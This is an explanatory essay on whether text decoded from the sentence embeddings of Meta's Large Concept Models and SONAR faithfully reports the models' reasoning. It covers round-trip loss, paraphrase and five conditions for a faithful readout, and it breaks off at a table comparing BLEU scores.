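# How reliably decoded sentence embeddings report the reasoning of Large Concept Models

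## How a Large Concept Model works and when its decoded text would be a faithful report

A Large Concept Model (LCM) is a language model that writes one sentence at a time. Most language models pick one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. An LCM instead predicts a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the next sentence, and a separate network turns the list into words. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, introduced the design in *Large Concept Models* (December 2024). They call the unit an LCM works with a "concept". They hope to make concepts more abstract over time, but in the models they built, a concept is one sentence.

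The same network can turn every list of numbers the model produces into a sentence, so a person can follow the model's progress through a document in plain language. This makes an LCM look more readable than models whose reasoning is purely internal. But a decoded sentence can misrepresent the numbers it came from, and even an accurate one may describe numbers that have no effect on what the model does next.

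### Sentences as points in a space

A vector is an ordered list of numbers that can serve as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers locate a point on a map, and 1,024 numbers locate a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, where distances are calculated the same way. A sentence embedding is the vector that a neural network assigns to a sentence after being trained to place sentences with similar meanings near one another. An encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and a decoder is one that turns a vector into a sentence. An LCM needs both, but many embedding systems have only an encoder because people use them to search and compare texts and don't need to turn the vectors back into words.

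Meta's model uses an existing encoder and decoder, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, built from a translation model and which cover 200 languages. The SONAR encoder passes a sentence through a 24-layer transformer, the standard neural network design for language, and averages the resulting token vectors into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The decoder then writes a sentence token by token, using only that vector and the words it has already written. Unlike the decoder in an ordinary translation model, it cannot look back at the tokens of the source, so a detail missing from the vector can reappear in the text only as a guess.

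Encoding a text and then decoding the result, a round trip, can produce a paraphrase that is good enough for most purposes but not an exact copy. Duquenne and colleagues give the example of a long sentence about a professor of medicine at Dalhousie University who comments on diabetes research. The decoded sentence keeps the name, the university and the province, but changes "chair" to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned", and "early days" to "early stages".

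Three measures come up constantly in work on these spaces. Euclidean distance, which Barrault and colleagues write as ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between two points:

d(x, y) = √( (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … )

Cosine similarity compares only the directions in which two vectors point from the origin. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite:

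cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The two measures can give different results. For example, the points (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart, but their cosine similarity is 1 because they lie in the same direction from the origin.

BLEU compares texts instead of vectors. It counts how many of a text's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a reference text, and it lowers the score if the text is too short. Researchers report it on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. When used to compare a sentence with its own round trip, it is called AutoBLEU or auto-encoding BLEU, and it is the usual measure of how well sentences can be recovered from their embeddings.

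BLEU is a weak test of meaning because it scores overlap in words and word sequences. If the reference is "The truck will not reach the bridge before six" and the result is "The truck will reach the bridge before six", all eight words of the result and six of its seven adjacent word pairs match the reference, though the two sentences contradict each other. A careful rewording with different vocabulary would score far worse. Barrault and colleagues therefore also compare texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors in an encoder unrelated to SONAR, which tolerates rewording better. This measure can also miss the dropped "not", because the vectors of two opposite statements about the same truck can lie close together.

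### One document through the model

Suppose a dispatcher gives an LCM this note to continue: "The bridge at Alder closes at six. The truck leaves the depot at four. The drive to the bridge takes three hours."

A program first splits the note into sentences. This can be difficult because real documents contain headings, broken punctuation and sentences half a page long. Barrault and colleagues tried two splitting programs on 10,000 documents, about half a million sentences, and scored each program by the AutoBLEU of the pieces it produced. Long pieces scored noticeably worse, especially those over 250 characters. They chose Segment any Text with a limit of 200 characters per piece, so a "concept" is sometimes only part of a long sentence.

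The SONAR encoder then turns each of the three sentences into a vector. The LCM receives only these vectors, without the words or a label for the language the dispatcher wrote in. From them it computes a fourth vector, called a predicted vector because the LCM produced it and no encoder derived it from an actual sentence. The SONAR decoder turns this vector into text, ideally something like "The truck will not reach the bridge in time."

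Both ends of this pipeline are frozen, so training the LCM changes only the part in the middle. Barrault and colleagues built that part in several ways.

The simplest is the Base-LCM, a regression model. It reads the preceding vectors and outputs one vector, and training penalises the squared distance between that output and the vector of the sentence that really came next. In symbols, with xₙ for the true vector and x̂ₙ for the predicted one:

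x̂ₙ = f(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), with loss ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖²

Most openings allow many different continuations. The prediction that minimizes this loss on average is a point somewhere in the middle of those continuations, which may not correspond to any sentence.

The diffusion models avoid predicting an average by borrowing a method from image generation. During training, the researchers add random noise to the vector of the true next sentence, and the model learns to recover the clean vector with the help of the preceding sentences. To generate a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 40 steps. Different starting noise leads to different sentences, so the model can produce one plausible continuation. In the One-Tower version, a single transformer both reads the context and removes the noise. The Two-Tower version has a contextualizer, which reads the preceding vectors, and a denoiser,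 which uses the contextualizer's output to remove the noise. Another family of models, which built each vector from a set of standard pieces, produced less coherent text than the diffusion models.

Barrault and colleagues compared these designs at about 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They then scaled the Two-Tower design to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or 142.4 billion sentences. The resulting language model works but has a visible weakness in its prose. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, its overlap with the reference summaries was 36.5, slightly above Llama-3.1-8B at 35.0 and Mistral-7B at 36.1. However, an automatic fluency measure scored it 0.77, compared with 0.97 for both of those models. The measure itself may explain some of that gap, since it scored the human-written reference summaries at only 0.85.

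To give the LCM a way to stop, the researchers ended every training document with the sentence "End of text." and encoded it like any other. Generation stops when a predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with either the vector of that sentence or the vector predicted just before it. The second case is a sign that the model has begun to repeat itself.

### What the model reads at the next step

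To predict the fifth sentence, the model needs the fourth as input, and there are two ways to supply it. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, tested both on a related model of their own. They write the next input as M(x̂), where x̂ is the predicted vector and M is a mapping. In continuous inference, M leaves the predicted vector unchanged. In re-encoded inference, which they call "discretized", M(x̂) = encode(decode(x̂)), so the vector is decoded into a sentence and the model receives the encoding of that sentence. Re-encoding takes more computation, and Hwang and colleagues use it to limit the build-up of errors from step to step.

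Under re-encoded inference, the model works from the decoded text at each step, so if the decoder drops a detail from the fourth sentence, the model loses that detail too. A reader of the text has therefore seen everything that passed from one step to the next. Under continuous inference, the text isn't fed back into the model, so the model still has any detail the decoder drops.

Meta's LCM uses continuous inference. It feeds each predicted vector back into the model unchanged and never uses the decoded text as input to a later step.

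Several remarks by Barrault and colleagues, none decisive alone, suggest that the LCM feeds each predicted vector back into the model without decoding it. They observe that an earlier sentence-level model, SentenceVAE, has different input and output spaces and so can run only by decoding each predicted sentence and encoding it again. The LCM reads and writes in the same space, so it does not have this constraint. Barrault and colleagues also point out that a finished sequence of vectors can be decoded into a second language without repeating the reasoning, which fits a loop that runs without using any particular language. The rule against repetition also compares each predicted vector directly with the previous one.

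The released code shows more directly that the Two-Tower generator produces its vectors without using decoded text. Meta published training code for the Base-LCM and the Two-Tower model, with recipes at the 1.6-billion size, according to the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Large Concept Models*. A script in mimir-lcm's *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B*, which accompanies a 2026 model by Elio Musacchio, Lucia Siciliani and Pierpaolo Basile, runs Meta's Two-Tower generator. The script encodes the prompt sentences with SONAR and passes the generator the model, a few settings, the vector for "End of text." and the prompt vectors, but no encoder or decoder. It calls the SONAR decoder to print the output only after the generator has returned a complete sequence of vectors. For the Base-LCM, the only evidence is the paper, which gives the repetition rule in its description of that model.

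During training, every vector in the context comes from a real sentence, but during generation the context gradually fills with the model's own predictions, which may lie in parts of the embedding space where no real sentence would. Barrault and colleagues compare their architectures mostly under the training condition, where the model makes a single prediction from a real document. Their published distances therefore describe the first prediction after human text, not later ones that build on the model's own output.

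Two of those distances will matter for judging predicted vectors. The plain one, ℓ2, runs from the predicted vector to the vector of the true next sentence. The round-trip version, ℓ2-r, decodes the predicted vector, encodes the text that comes out, and measures from there to the same target:

ℓ2-r = ‖encode(decode(x̂ₙ)) − xₙ‖

A gap between the two distances suggests that decoding has moved the vector, as would happen if the decoder pulled an odd vector toward the nearest ordinary sentence. The round-trip residual, ‖encode(decode(x̂ₙ)) − x̂ₙ‖, is a more direct measure for a reader of the text. It measures how far the decoded text's embedding is from the vector the text supposedly reports, without using the true next sentence. The two published distances do not determine this residual, because two points can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other.

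### The case for calling these models legible

Barrault and colleagues say that the design offers better "readability of long-form output by a human" and "facilitates local interactive edits by a user", among other advantages. They attribute both to the explicit hierarchy of sentences above words. A user who dislikes the fourth sentence can replace it and let the model continue from there.

These modest claims are about the model's output. The larger idea, that decoding the vectors shows how the model reasons, draws on another item in the same list, which describes the LCM as a model of "the underlying reasoning process" and not of its expression in one language. If the sequence of vectors is the reasoning, and every vector can be decoded, then the reasoning can be read. The paper's experiments do not test this natural inference, since they measure the quality of the generated text and never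 compare a decoded sentence with what the model did next.

One experiment in the paper comes close to producing a readable intermediate step. The researchers trained a One-Tower model to produce, at paragraph breaks, an extra vector encoding a short description of the upcoming topic, and then to continue from that plan. An automatic judge rated the coherence of its texts at 2.82 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 2.74 for the same model without plans. The plan is not part of the finished text, but a person could still decode it to learn the upcoming topic, provided that the decoded text matches what the vector represents when the model uses it.

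Hwang and colleagues make the stronger claim explicitly. They adapted GPT-2, a small token-level model from 2019, to predict sentence vectors on problems in mathematics, logic, common sense and planning. They also built SentenceLens, a tool that decodes the model's intermediate states into what they call "interpretable sentences". They say it offers "intuitive transparency into the model's internal reasoning trajectories". They built their encoder and decoder from GPT-2 as well, so results about SONAR do not automatically apply to their model, or vice versa. They also note that a user who wants only the answer can save computation by not decoding the intermediate steps.

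The appeal of a Large Concept Model's decoder is clearest in comparison with a method such as Coconut, which Hwang and colleagues use as a baseline. Coconut lets a language model reason by feeding its last hidden state, the vector from which it would normally choose a word, back in as the next input. These states have no decoder to turn them into sentences, so anyone who wants to read them must first build a tool for doing so and then show that its output is accurate.

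Two features of an LCM's training make it more likely that a predicted vector means roughly what its decoded text means. The decoder is finished before the LCM's training begins, so training the LCM cannot change how the decoder turns a vector into text. Training also pushes every prediction toward the vector of a human-written sentence. But a predicted vector could still contain information that the decoder leaves out of the text and the LCM uses in its next step.

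Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) changed the training method in *SONAR-LLM*. Their model still predicts SONAR vectors, but it is trained through the frozen decoder, so the loss depends on how much probability the decoder, given the predicted vector, assigns to the words of the true next sentence. This favors vectors that decode well, whereas Meta's training favors vectors close to a target. They compared it with LCMs trained using Meta's own code, on simple children's stories. GPT-4o rated the coherence of the continuations at 6.0 for SONAR-LLM, 2.9 for the diffusion LCM, 1.3 for the regression LCM and 8.1 for an ordinary token-level model. The models had at most 900 million parameters and the text was deliberately easy, so the ranking may not hold at Meta's scale.

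Several projects extended or modified the approach in 2026. Mimir-1.6B is a new set of weights for the Two-Tower architecture, aimed at multilingual use. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* extends SONAR to images and video, and finds that an LCM trained only on English text can handle visual concepts placed in the same space. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* still predicts units larger than a token, but it replaces the continuous space with a discrete one and so has no SONAR-style sentence vector.

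### Five conditions for a faithful report

A readout is text decoded from a vector and taken as a report of what the model holds at that step. It is a faithful report if five conditions are met. The conditions depend on different parts of the system, so each can fail while the other parts work correctly. The dispatcher's note gives an example of each.

*Preservation* means that the vector keeps the distinctions that matter. Suppose the dispatcher corrects the closing time from six to eight, but the encoder gives both versions the same vector, which holds only that the bridge closes in the evening. The vector decodes to "The bridge at Alder closes in the evening", which describes it accurately. But the prompt still contains the word "eight", so anyone who reads it will assume that the model has that fact to work with. Local editing also fails here, because the edit changed the text but not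 the model's input. Which distinctions matter depends on the purpose. Few readers will mind if "cautioned" becomes "warned", but the exact closing time determines whether the truck can cross.

*Validity* means that the predicted vector lies where the decoder is reliable, which in practice is near the vectors of real sentences, because SONAR's decoder was trained in that region. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, "The truck will wait at the depot" and "The truck will take the northern road", and the model predicts a point halfway between them that encodes no sentence. The decoder still outputs a sentence, such as "The truck will wait on the northern road", which is fluent and plausible but matches neither option. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that small modelling errors could produce vectors that do not correspond to valid sentences.

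*Sourcing* requires the decoded text to come from the vector and not from what the decoder, which is also a language model, has learned about which sentences are likely. Suppose the model makes an odd mistake and predicts exactly the vector of "The driver parked the truck on the river." The vector is a normal one and fully encodes the mistake. But trucks in the decoder's training text are parked by rivers, so the decoder prints "by the river". The transcript now looks sensible, and the only sign of the mistake is gone. Duquenne and colleagues warn of this effect when they discuss their translation scores, noting that some of the information in a decoded sentence may come from the decoder's own language modelling and not from the embedding.

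*Use* means that later steps depend on the text's content. Suppose the fourth readout is "The truck will not reach the bridge in time" and the fifth is "It should take the northern road", so that the fourth looks like the reason for the fifth. If we replace the fourth vector with the encoding of "The truck will reach the bridge with an hour to spare", the model might still recommend the northern road, because most delivery notes in its training data end with a detour. In that case, the fourth readout was accurate about its vector but wrong as an explanation of the recommendation, because the vector made no difference to what followed.

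The last condition, *coverage*, is that the reasoning passes through the sentence vectors. Suppose the model goes directly from the dispatcher's three sentences to "The truck should take the northern road." It runs many layers of computation between the third vector and the fourth, and a diffusion model runs 40 rounds of it. In that computation, the model may have compared an arrival at seven with a closing time of six, or it may equally have relied on some regularity about northern roads. Every readout in the transcript is accurate and influences what comes next, but the transcript omits the step a reader would most like to check, because the model never produced it as a sentence.

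The measures described earlier test these conditions only in part. A high AutoBLEU on real sentences is evidence for preservation, but the score is the same whether the vector kept a word or the decoder guessed it, so it does not separate preservation from sourcing. The round-trip residual of a predicted vector is mainly evidence about validity. Even a small residual does not establish validity, because a difference that matters to the next step may take up very little distance in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Comparing a text with its vector cannot test use or coverage. Testing use requires changing a vector and checking whether the later sentences change too, and testing coverage requires examining what happens inside the network between one sentence and the next.

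## What a sentence loses when it is encoded and decoded

Preservation is the easiest of the five conditions to test on real sentences, because we know that a perfect round trip would return the original. What SONAR loses depends heavily on what its makers trained it to keep, and they gave exact wording low priority.

### Three objectives and one vector

Duquenne and colleagues started from NLLB 1B, a Meta translation model with about a billion parameters. They inserted the single averaged vector between its encoder and decoder, then trained both halves for 100,000 steps on a combination of three objectives.

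The main training objective is translation. The encoder reads a sentence in one language and the decoder must write it in another, so the vector must hold whatever a translation would preserve. A French sentence and its English translation can still have vectors that are far apart, because a deep decoder can learn to turn both into the same text.

A distance objective pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together by penalising the squared distance between them. On its own, it could be minimised by giving every sentence the same vector, which would be useless. The translation objective prevents this because the decoder needs different vectors to write different sentences.

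Denoising auto-encoding pushes fine detail into the vector. The encoder receives a corrupted sentence and the decoder has to restore the original in the same language. Duquenne and colleagues preferred this to plain copying, which is so easy to learn that it crowds out translation. The total that training minimizes is

L = L(translation) + 0.1 · L(distance) + 0.01 · L(denoising)

These weights may explain why encoding and decoding the sentence about diabetes research changed "cautioned" to "warned". The two verbs often share a translation, so two of the three objectives do little to train the encoder to distinguish them, and the objective that does has very little weight. "Six" and "eight", however, have different translations in every language.

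### What exact wording costs

Duquenne and colleagues tried several mixtures before settling on this one. They scored each on translation, on reconstruction in the same language, and on a search test that needs no decoder. In the search test, a program looks for the English vector nearest to the vector of a foreign sentence. The candidates include versions of the correct translation with a changed name, number or causal relation. The scores below are averages over the 200 languages.

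| Training objectives (weight) | Translation into English, BLEU | Reconstruction, BLEU | Search errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 33.2 | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation + plain auto-encoding (1) | 17.6 | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation + denoising auto-encoding (0.1) | 31.6 | 41.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation + distance (0.1) | 31.7 | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| SONAR: translation + distance (0.1) + denoising (0.01) | 32.9 | 32.4 | 15.2% |
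| SONAR with a retrained decoder | 32.7 | 41.7 | 15.2% |

With plain auto-encoding at full weight, the reconstruction score reached 94.6. One fixed-size vector can therefore hold nearly all the wording of a typical test sentence, and Duquenne and colleagues conclude that the fixed size is not a hard limit. But the score for translation into English fell by almost half, and the search test failed about two-thirds of the time. The encoder had learned a separate representation for each language, so a sentence and its translation were no longer close together.

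Replacing plain copying with denoising at a tenth of the weight recovered most of the lost translation quality, but reconstruction dropped to 41.6. Because the method and the weight changed together, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. Cutting the weight to 0.01 and adding the distance objective produced SONAR, with reconstruction at 32.4. Its makers gave up fidelity to the wording to get vectors that depend on meaning rather than language, which made SONAR attractive for an LCM. Barrault and colleagues describe the same tension in LCMs, which need lossless encoding for names and numbers but abstraction for reasoning.

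The search test also compares the vectors directly, so the decoder cannot affect the results. SONAR does much better for well-resourced languages than its 200-language average, with error rates of 4.8% for French, 6.5% for Russian and 7.9% for Spanish. In a typical error, an altered English sentence lay closer to the French sentence than the correct translation did. The altered number or name may still have affected the vector, but less than the ordinary differences between a sentence and its translation did.

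### How well English comes back

An average over 200 languages includes many with little training text, so it understates how SONAR performs on English, the language of most LCM experiments. Barrault and colleagues measured English reconstruction on four kinds of text. They used the full development set of Flores, a translation benchmark, and 10,000 random sentences from each of the other sources. They tested SONAR's own decoder and a version they had trained further.

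| Text | SONAR decoder | Noise-trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flores | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 75.9 | 87.6 |
| Gutenberg books | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 web pages | 75.7 | 87.5 |

The researchers further trained the decoder on a sample of the LCM's own English training text, adding random noise to the vectors so that it would handle imperfect predictions better. However, the table reports scores on clean vectors, and it doesn't separate the effect of training with noise from the effect of training on ordinary English prose. Familiarity with the text may have mattered, since scores rose by 15.1 points on Books but only 8.5 on Flores, which most resembles the translation data that SONAR's decoder had already trained on.

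How much change does a score of 88 allow? Take a sentence of twenty words in which the round trip replaces one word somewhere in the middle. Nineteen of the 20 single words still match, along with 17 of the 19 word pairs, 15 of the 18 triples and 13 of the 17 four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions:

(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.858, or 85.8

If two words are replaced, well apart from each other and from the ends of the sentence, the score is 70.8. The noise-trained decoder therefore scores about as well as if it changed one word in every twenty-word sentence, and SONAR's decoder as if it changed one or two. The real errors are surely less evenly spread, with some sentences copied perfectly and others poorly.

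Because BLEU ignores meaning, a decoder could get a corpus score in the high 80s whether it only swapped synonyms or got a figure wrong in every sentence. The score does rule out wholesale loss, since a decoder that kept only the topic of each sentence would score far lower. These results are good for readers who want the gist of a document, but they don't show whether the figures in a calculation were decoded correctly.

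### Long sentences

The encoder produces 1,024 numbers whether a sentence has five words or fifty. This probably explains why reconstruction was poor beyond 250 characters, which led Barrault and colleagues to cap pieces at 200. When a sentence exceeds the cap, Segment any Text splits it at the next most likely boundary it has estimated. The alternative, spaCy, split at punctuation under the same cap and scored slightly but consistently lower.

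Elsewhere in the same paper, Barrault and colleagues remark that reconstruction falls by only 1–2% for long sentences, but they base this on an analysis that plots lengths up to about 250 characters. The remark is consistent with the earlier finding if reconstruction holds up reasonably well to around that length and deteriorates beyond it, though they do not say this explicitly.

Capping sentence length can separate clauses that depend on each other. Suppose the dispatcher writes a long sentence saying that if the truck leaves after four and the bridge has not extended its hours, the driver must take the northern road. Splitting it may produce one vector for the conditions and another for the instruction. Even if each half is encoded and decoded perfectly, the "if" that joined them must be inferred from the order of the vectors. Barrault and colleagues note that a cut in the wrong place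 can also leave a fragment that is harder to decode reliably than the whole sentence. They suggest that a sentence of more than 120 characters might reasonably count as several concepts, but finer splitting doesn't necessarily separate those concepts well.

### Numbers, links and technical phrases

Some text is more easily corrupted than its length would predict. Barrault and colleagues added noise to the vectors of 50 million text fragments, decoded the results, and examined the 5% that were corrupted most. These were typically links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries, and passages that switch between languages. Short but complex technical phrases also tended to be corrupted more than everyday phrases of similar length. The researchers suspect that SONAR's training data contained little of this material, or that its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles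 it badly.

This ranking shows what is lost first when a vector is slightly wrong, not what SONAR loses when the vector is exactly right. Barrault and colleagues say that SONAR reconstructs texts containing links, references, numbers or code "surprisingly well". But an LCM's predictions are never exactly right, and the same researchers warn that generated sentences with such content may be less accurate. Encoding and decoding a sentence directly is therefore the best case for preserving a number, and text decoded from a working LCM's predictions will usually be less accurate.

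Readers can often recover a lost word in ordinary prose from its context. If one word is missing from "The truck will not reach the ___ before it closes", most people who know the story can fill it in. But nothing in the rest of a sentence distinguishes invoice number 48213 from 48231, so if the vector doesn't preserve the digits, neither the decoder nor the reader can recover them. The same is largely true of links and variable names.

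A record of reasoning is full of this material, and damage to it is hard to see because the decoded sentence can still be fluent. Suppose the vector of the dispatcher's third sentence keeps "three hours" but is decoded as "The drive to the bridge takes one hour." An auditor would read that the truck leaves at four, needs one hour and will miss a six o'clock closing, and would conclude that the model can't add, even though its arithmetic was right and only the decoded figure was wrong. The opposite error is worse for an auditor, because a wrongly decoded figure could make a bad inference look sound.

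### Autoencoders for one kind of text

Hwang and colleagues show how much better reconstruction can be when the text covers a narrow range and the goal is to copy it exactly. They trained GPT-2 as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reproduces it, and used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. The sentence vector is the model's hidden state at the last token. They measured exact match, the share of unseen sentences that the model reproduced without any errors.

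Exact match was 98.5% on the steps of worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 100% on both the logic puzzles of ProsQA and Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. It was also 98.5% on common-sense questions, but that question set was too small to train an autoencoder, so the one used was trained on about 100,000 educational web documents.

Exact match is far stricter than BLEU because one altered digit counts as total failure, so these figures are strong evidence that a single vector can carry the numbers in a reasoning step. Hwang and colleagues' base model, the smallest version of GPT-2, has hidden states of only 768 dimensions, fewer than SONAR's 1,024. But 1.5% of steps still fail, and if these errors were independent, about one in seven ten-step solutions would contain at least one altered step (1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14).

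Encoding and decoding sentences is much harder for SONAR than for a Blocksworld autoencoder. SONAR covers 200 languages and any subject, while the autoencoder handles a small vocabulary in a few fixed patterns. Hwang and colleagues note that a larger language space is more difficult.

The vectors that reproduced text faithfully were often not the best ones for reasoning. Hwang and colleagues also trained "contextual" vectors to predict the next step from the question and the steps so far. With continuous inference, a model using the copying vectors solved 29.6% of the GSM8K problems and 30.8% of the Blocksworld ones, while the better of two contextual versions solved 38.3% and 80.8%. The 98.5% figure does not apply to contextual vectors, because the encoder never sees the sentence that the decoder is supposed to write. This trade-off between wording and task performance resembles the one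 SONAR's developers faced between wording and translation. A designer who cares mainly about correct answers would have some reason to give up the more legible vectors.

### Omnilingual SONAR

Meta has since built a successor, described in *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026). Its encoder and decoder are both derived from Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose language model. The vector still has 1,024 numbers. The decoder has 1.8 billion parameters and takes a short written instruction that names the output language. As in the earlier system, it receives information about the source sentence only through the vector. After completing the encoder, the researchers froze it and trained the decoder further on translation.

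They also changed what the encoder learns to keep. They replaced SONAR's distance objective with a contrastive one, which pulls translations together and pushes other sentences away. For the last stage of building the core 200-language space, a larger Llama model wrote near-copies of each training sentence with small changes of meaning. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these included a version with "not" and one with "12 special mission units". The encoder had to place these near-copies measurably apart from the original, so this stage trained it almost directly for preservation.

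On the search test with doctored sentences, across some 200 languages, the error rate fell from 15.3% for SONAR to 6.1%. In a smaller trial, Janeiro and colleagues added the training components one at a time. The contrastive objective alone gave an error rate of 16.2%. Requiring that a decoder be able to translate from the vector cut this to 9.0%, and adding the near-copies cut it to 7.1%. The decoding requirement gave the largest improvement, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read such vectors.

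Omnilingual SONAR added program code and mathematical expressions to the training data, but paired them with explanations in words, so its decoder may describe a formula instead of reproducing it. Code remains difficult, with an error rate of 16.6% when matching a snippet in one programming language to its equivalent in another, compared with 26.9% for SONAR.

Janeiro and colleagues assess the decoder mainly by translating into English. On Flores, their system scored 55.4 on chrF++, a measure of overlapping character and word sequences, compared with 52.9 for SONAR. NLLB-3B, a translation model whose decoder has access to every token of the source, scored 55.8. On xCOMET, a network trained to rate translation quality, the new system scored 0.878, higher than both SONAR (0.817) and NLLB-3B (0.849). For translation, then, encoding a sentence as one vector now loses little or no quality. These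 scores aren't comparable with the 79.5 and 88.0 for English reconstruction, because a sentence has many good translations but only one exact copy.

In a separate test of copying, Janeiro and colleagues trained a model to rebuild whole English documents from their sequences of sentence vectors. On 100 how-to articles averaging 6,725 characters, it scored 99.71 BLEU, with 99.6% of four-word sequences correct. This may overstate how well a single vector preserves exact details, because the model might recover an unclear name from neighboring vectors, and how-to guides contain few details like invoice numbers. Still, a language model could not score this high by guessing, so the vectors must have held almost all of the wording, even though the encoder's training rewarded translation and telling sentences apart, with no explicit reward for copying.

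The same work suggests that encoders handle long text poorly partly because of how they are trained. The researchers encoded entire documents as single vectors and altered some of the documents by removing, replacing or reordering sentences. A small version of the encoder, trained only on sentences, picked the wrong document 13.4% of the time. Another version of the same design, with a larger vocabulary and 9,000 further training steps on paragraph-length text, did so 2.3% of the time. Both versions produced vectors of the same size. Janeiro and colleagues think that training on sentences biases an encoder toward the beginning of a document, so a change near the end has too little effect on the vector.

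### Absent from the vector, or only from the text

When a sentence is encoded and decoded, a word can go missing either because the encoder left it out of the vector or because the decoder failed to write it even though the vector held it. The decoded text looks the same in both cases.

Changing the decoder helps tell these cases apart. The last two rows of Duquenne and colleagues' results share one encoder and therefore identical vectors. To retrain the decoder, the researchers encoded a sentence and its translation, picked a random point on the line between the two vectors, and taught the decoder to write the translation from that point. The task ranges from translating to copying, depending on where the point falls. Reconstruction rose from 32.4 to 41.7. The English decoder that Barrault and colleagues trained gained between 8.5 and 15.1 points, again on unchanged vectors. Much of the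 information that seemed lost was therefore probably in the vectors, and SONAR's original decoder was leaving it out. Some of the gain may instead come from better guessing, because a decoder trained on more English web text is better at predicting what such text contains.

Even if every decoder so far has failed to recover a detail, that doesn't prove the detail is absent from the vector, because a better decoder may find it. We can be sure that no decoder will separate two sentences with different meanings only if their vectors are practically the same. The noise-trained decoder still falls 12 to 14 points short of perfect reconstruction on these English texts. This shortfall is an upper limit on what it failed to recover, and it includes both information missing from the vectors and differences in the decoder's phrasing.

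If the encoder dropped the hour the bridge closes, the decoded phrase "in the evening" accurately reports the information available to the LCM. If the vector still holds "six" and the decoder left it out, the LCM can calculate with the exact hour, and someone reading the transcript will then see a precise conclusion drawn from a vague premise.

Decoder errors and encoder losses also need different repairs. Meta can replace the decoder without changing the LCM, as long as the new decoder reads the same vectors. Restoring a detail that the encoder never stored means changing the encoder, which changes the vectors, so an LCM trained on the old vectors would need retraining on the new ones.

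## When the decoded sentence is a paraphrase

Even when a vector preserves everything in a sentence, the decoder often words the sentence differently. Most of these changes are harmless, but one that reverses the meaning can read just as smoothly as one that keeps it, and the usual automatic measures distinguish poorly between the two.

### Why SONAR's decoder rewords

Translation training does not reward the decoder for repeating the source's words, which are in another language. Each target is one human translation among many acceptable ones, so the decoder learns to produce a likely sentence with the right meaning. It does much the same when the vector comes from an English sentence, because the objective that rewarded exact wording had so little weight in training.

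Barrault and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter LCM short news summaries and asked it to expand each one into a full article. They measured overlap with the original article using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. On summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the LCM scored 30.9, while three token-level models scored between 34.2 and 37.8. The researchers say they expected the lower score from "a decoder trained on a translation task that tends to paraphrase".

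The LCM paper did not swap the decoder to test whether its rewording lowered the model's ROUGE-L score when expanding summaries. The score alone can't settle this, because an LCM may also choose different things to say. Rewording by the decoder doesn't always lower overlap, since the same model scored slightly above all three token-level models when it wrote summaries instead of expanding them. The amount of input the model copied is more direct evidence. The LCM's expansions contained 73% of the three-word sequences in the summaries, compared with 80–82% for the other models. On XSum, another news collection, the figures were 56% and 89–96%. A model that repeated the same content in new words would score low on this measure, but so would a model that dropped part of the summary.

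### A reversed meaning in a fluent sentence

One SONAR user published a test that encoded a two-sentence description of SONAR as a single vector and then decoded it. The original ended with the claim that the vectors are partly universal across languages, so that "one can embed in French and decode in English". The decoded version ended with the claim that they "can be decoded into French and encoded into English".

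The original sentence describes going from French text to English text, while the decoded version describes going from English to French. Both name the same languages in the same order and mention the same two operations, but the decoder attached each operation to the wrong language. SONAR works in both directions, so the decoded sentence is still roughly true. A reader who checked the facts would therefore find little wrong with it, even though it misreports what the user wrote.

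The other changes in the test were mostly harmless. "Additionally" became "in addition", and "SONAR seems to work surprisingly well" became "it seems SONAR works surprisingly well". The decoder also changed the user's claim that the vectors are "to some degree" universal to "somehow" universal, which is harder to classify because it loses the point that they are only partly universal.

This test was harder for SONAR than normal LCM use, because the vector covered about 350 characters and Meta's pipeline limits each piece to 200. In the same online discussion, another person split a paragraph into five pieces and encoded each one separately. The first came back unchanged. In the others, "magnitude of noise" became "amount of noise" and "degrades" became "declines", but no relation was reversed. These two informal tests show that SONAR can reverse a relation without any sign of an error in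 the decoded text, but they aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

A workable line between paraphrase and changed meaning is that two sentences are paraphrases if neither could be true while the other is false. "The truck won't get to the bridge in time" and "The truck will reach the bridge too late" pass this test. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists three kinds of small edit that fail it:

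- A description moves to a different noun, as when "the old truck crossed the new bridge" becomes "the new truck crossed the old bridge".
- Two participants swap roles, as when "the truck blocked the van" becomes "the van blocked the truck".
- A negation appears, disappears or applies to something else, as when "not all the drivers left" becomes "all the drivers did not leave".

The French and English example swaps roles. For an LCM's reasoning, we should also consider changes in numbers and in strength, such as "must" becoming "should".

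### BLEU and the reversed sentence

BLEU does badly on this example. The table compares four versions of the clause. The second and third are invented for the comparison, and the last is SONAR's output.

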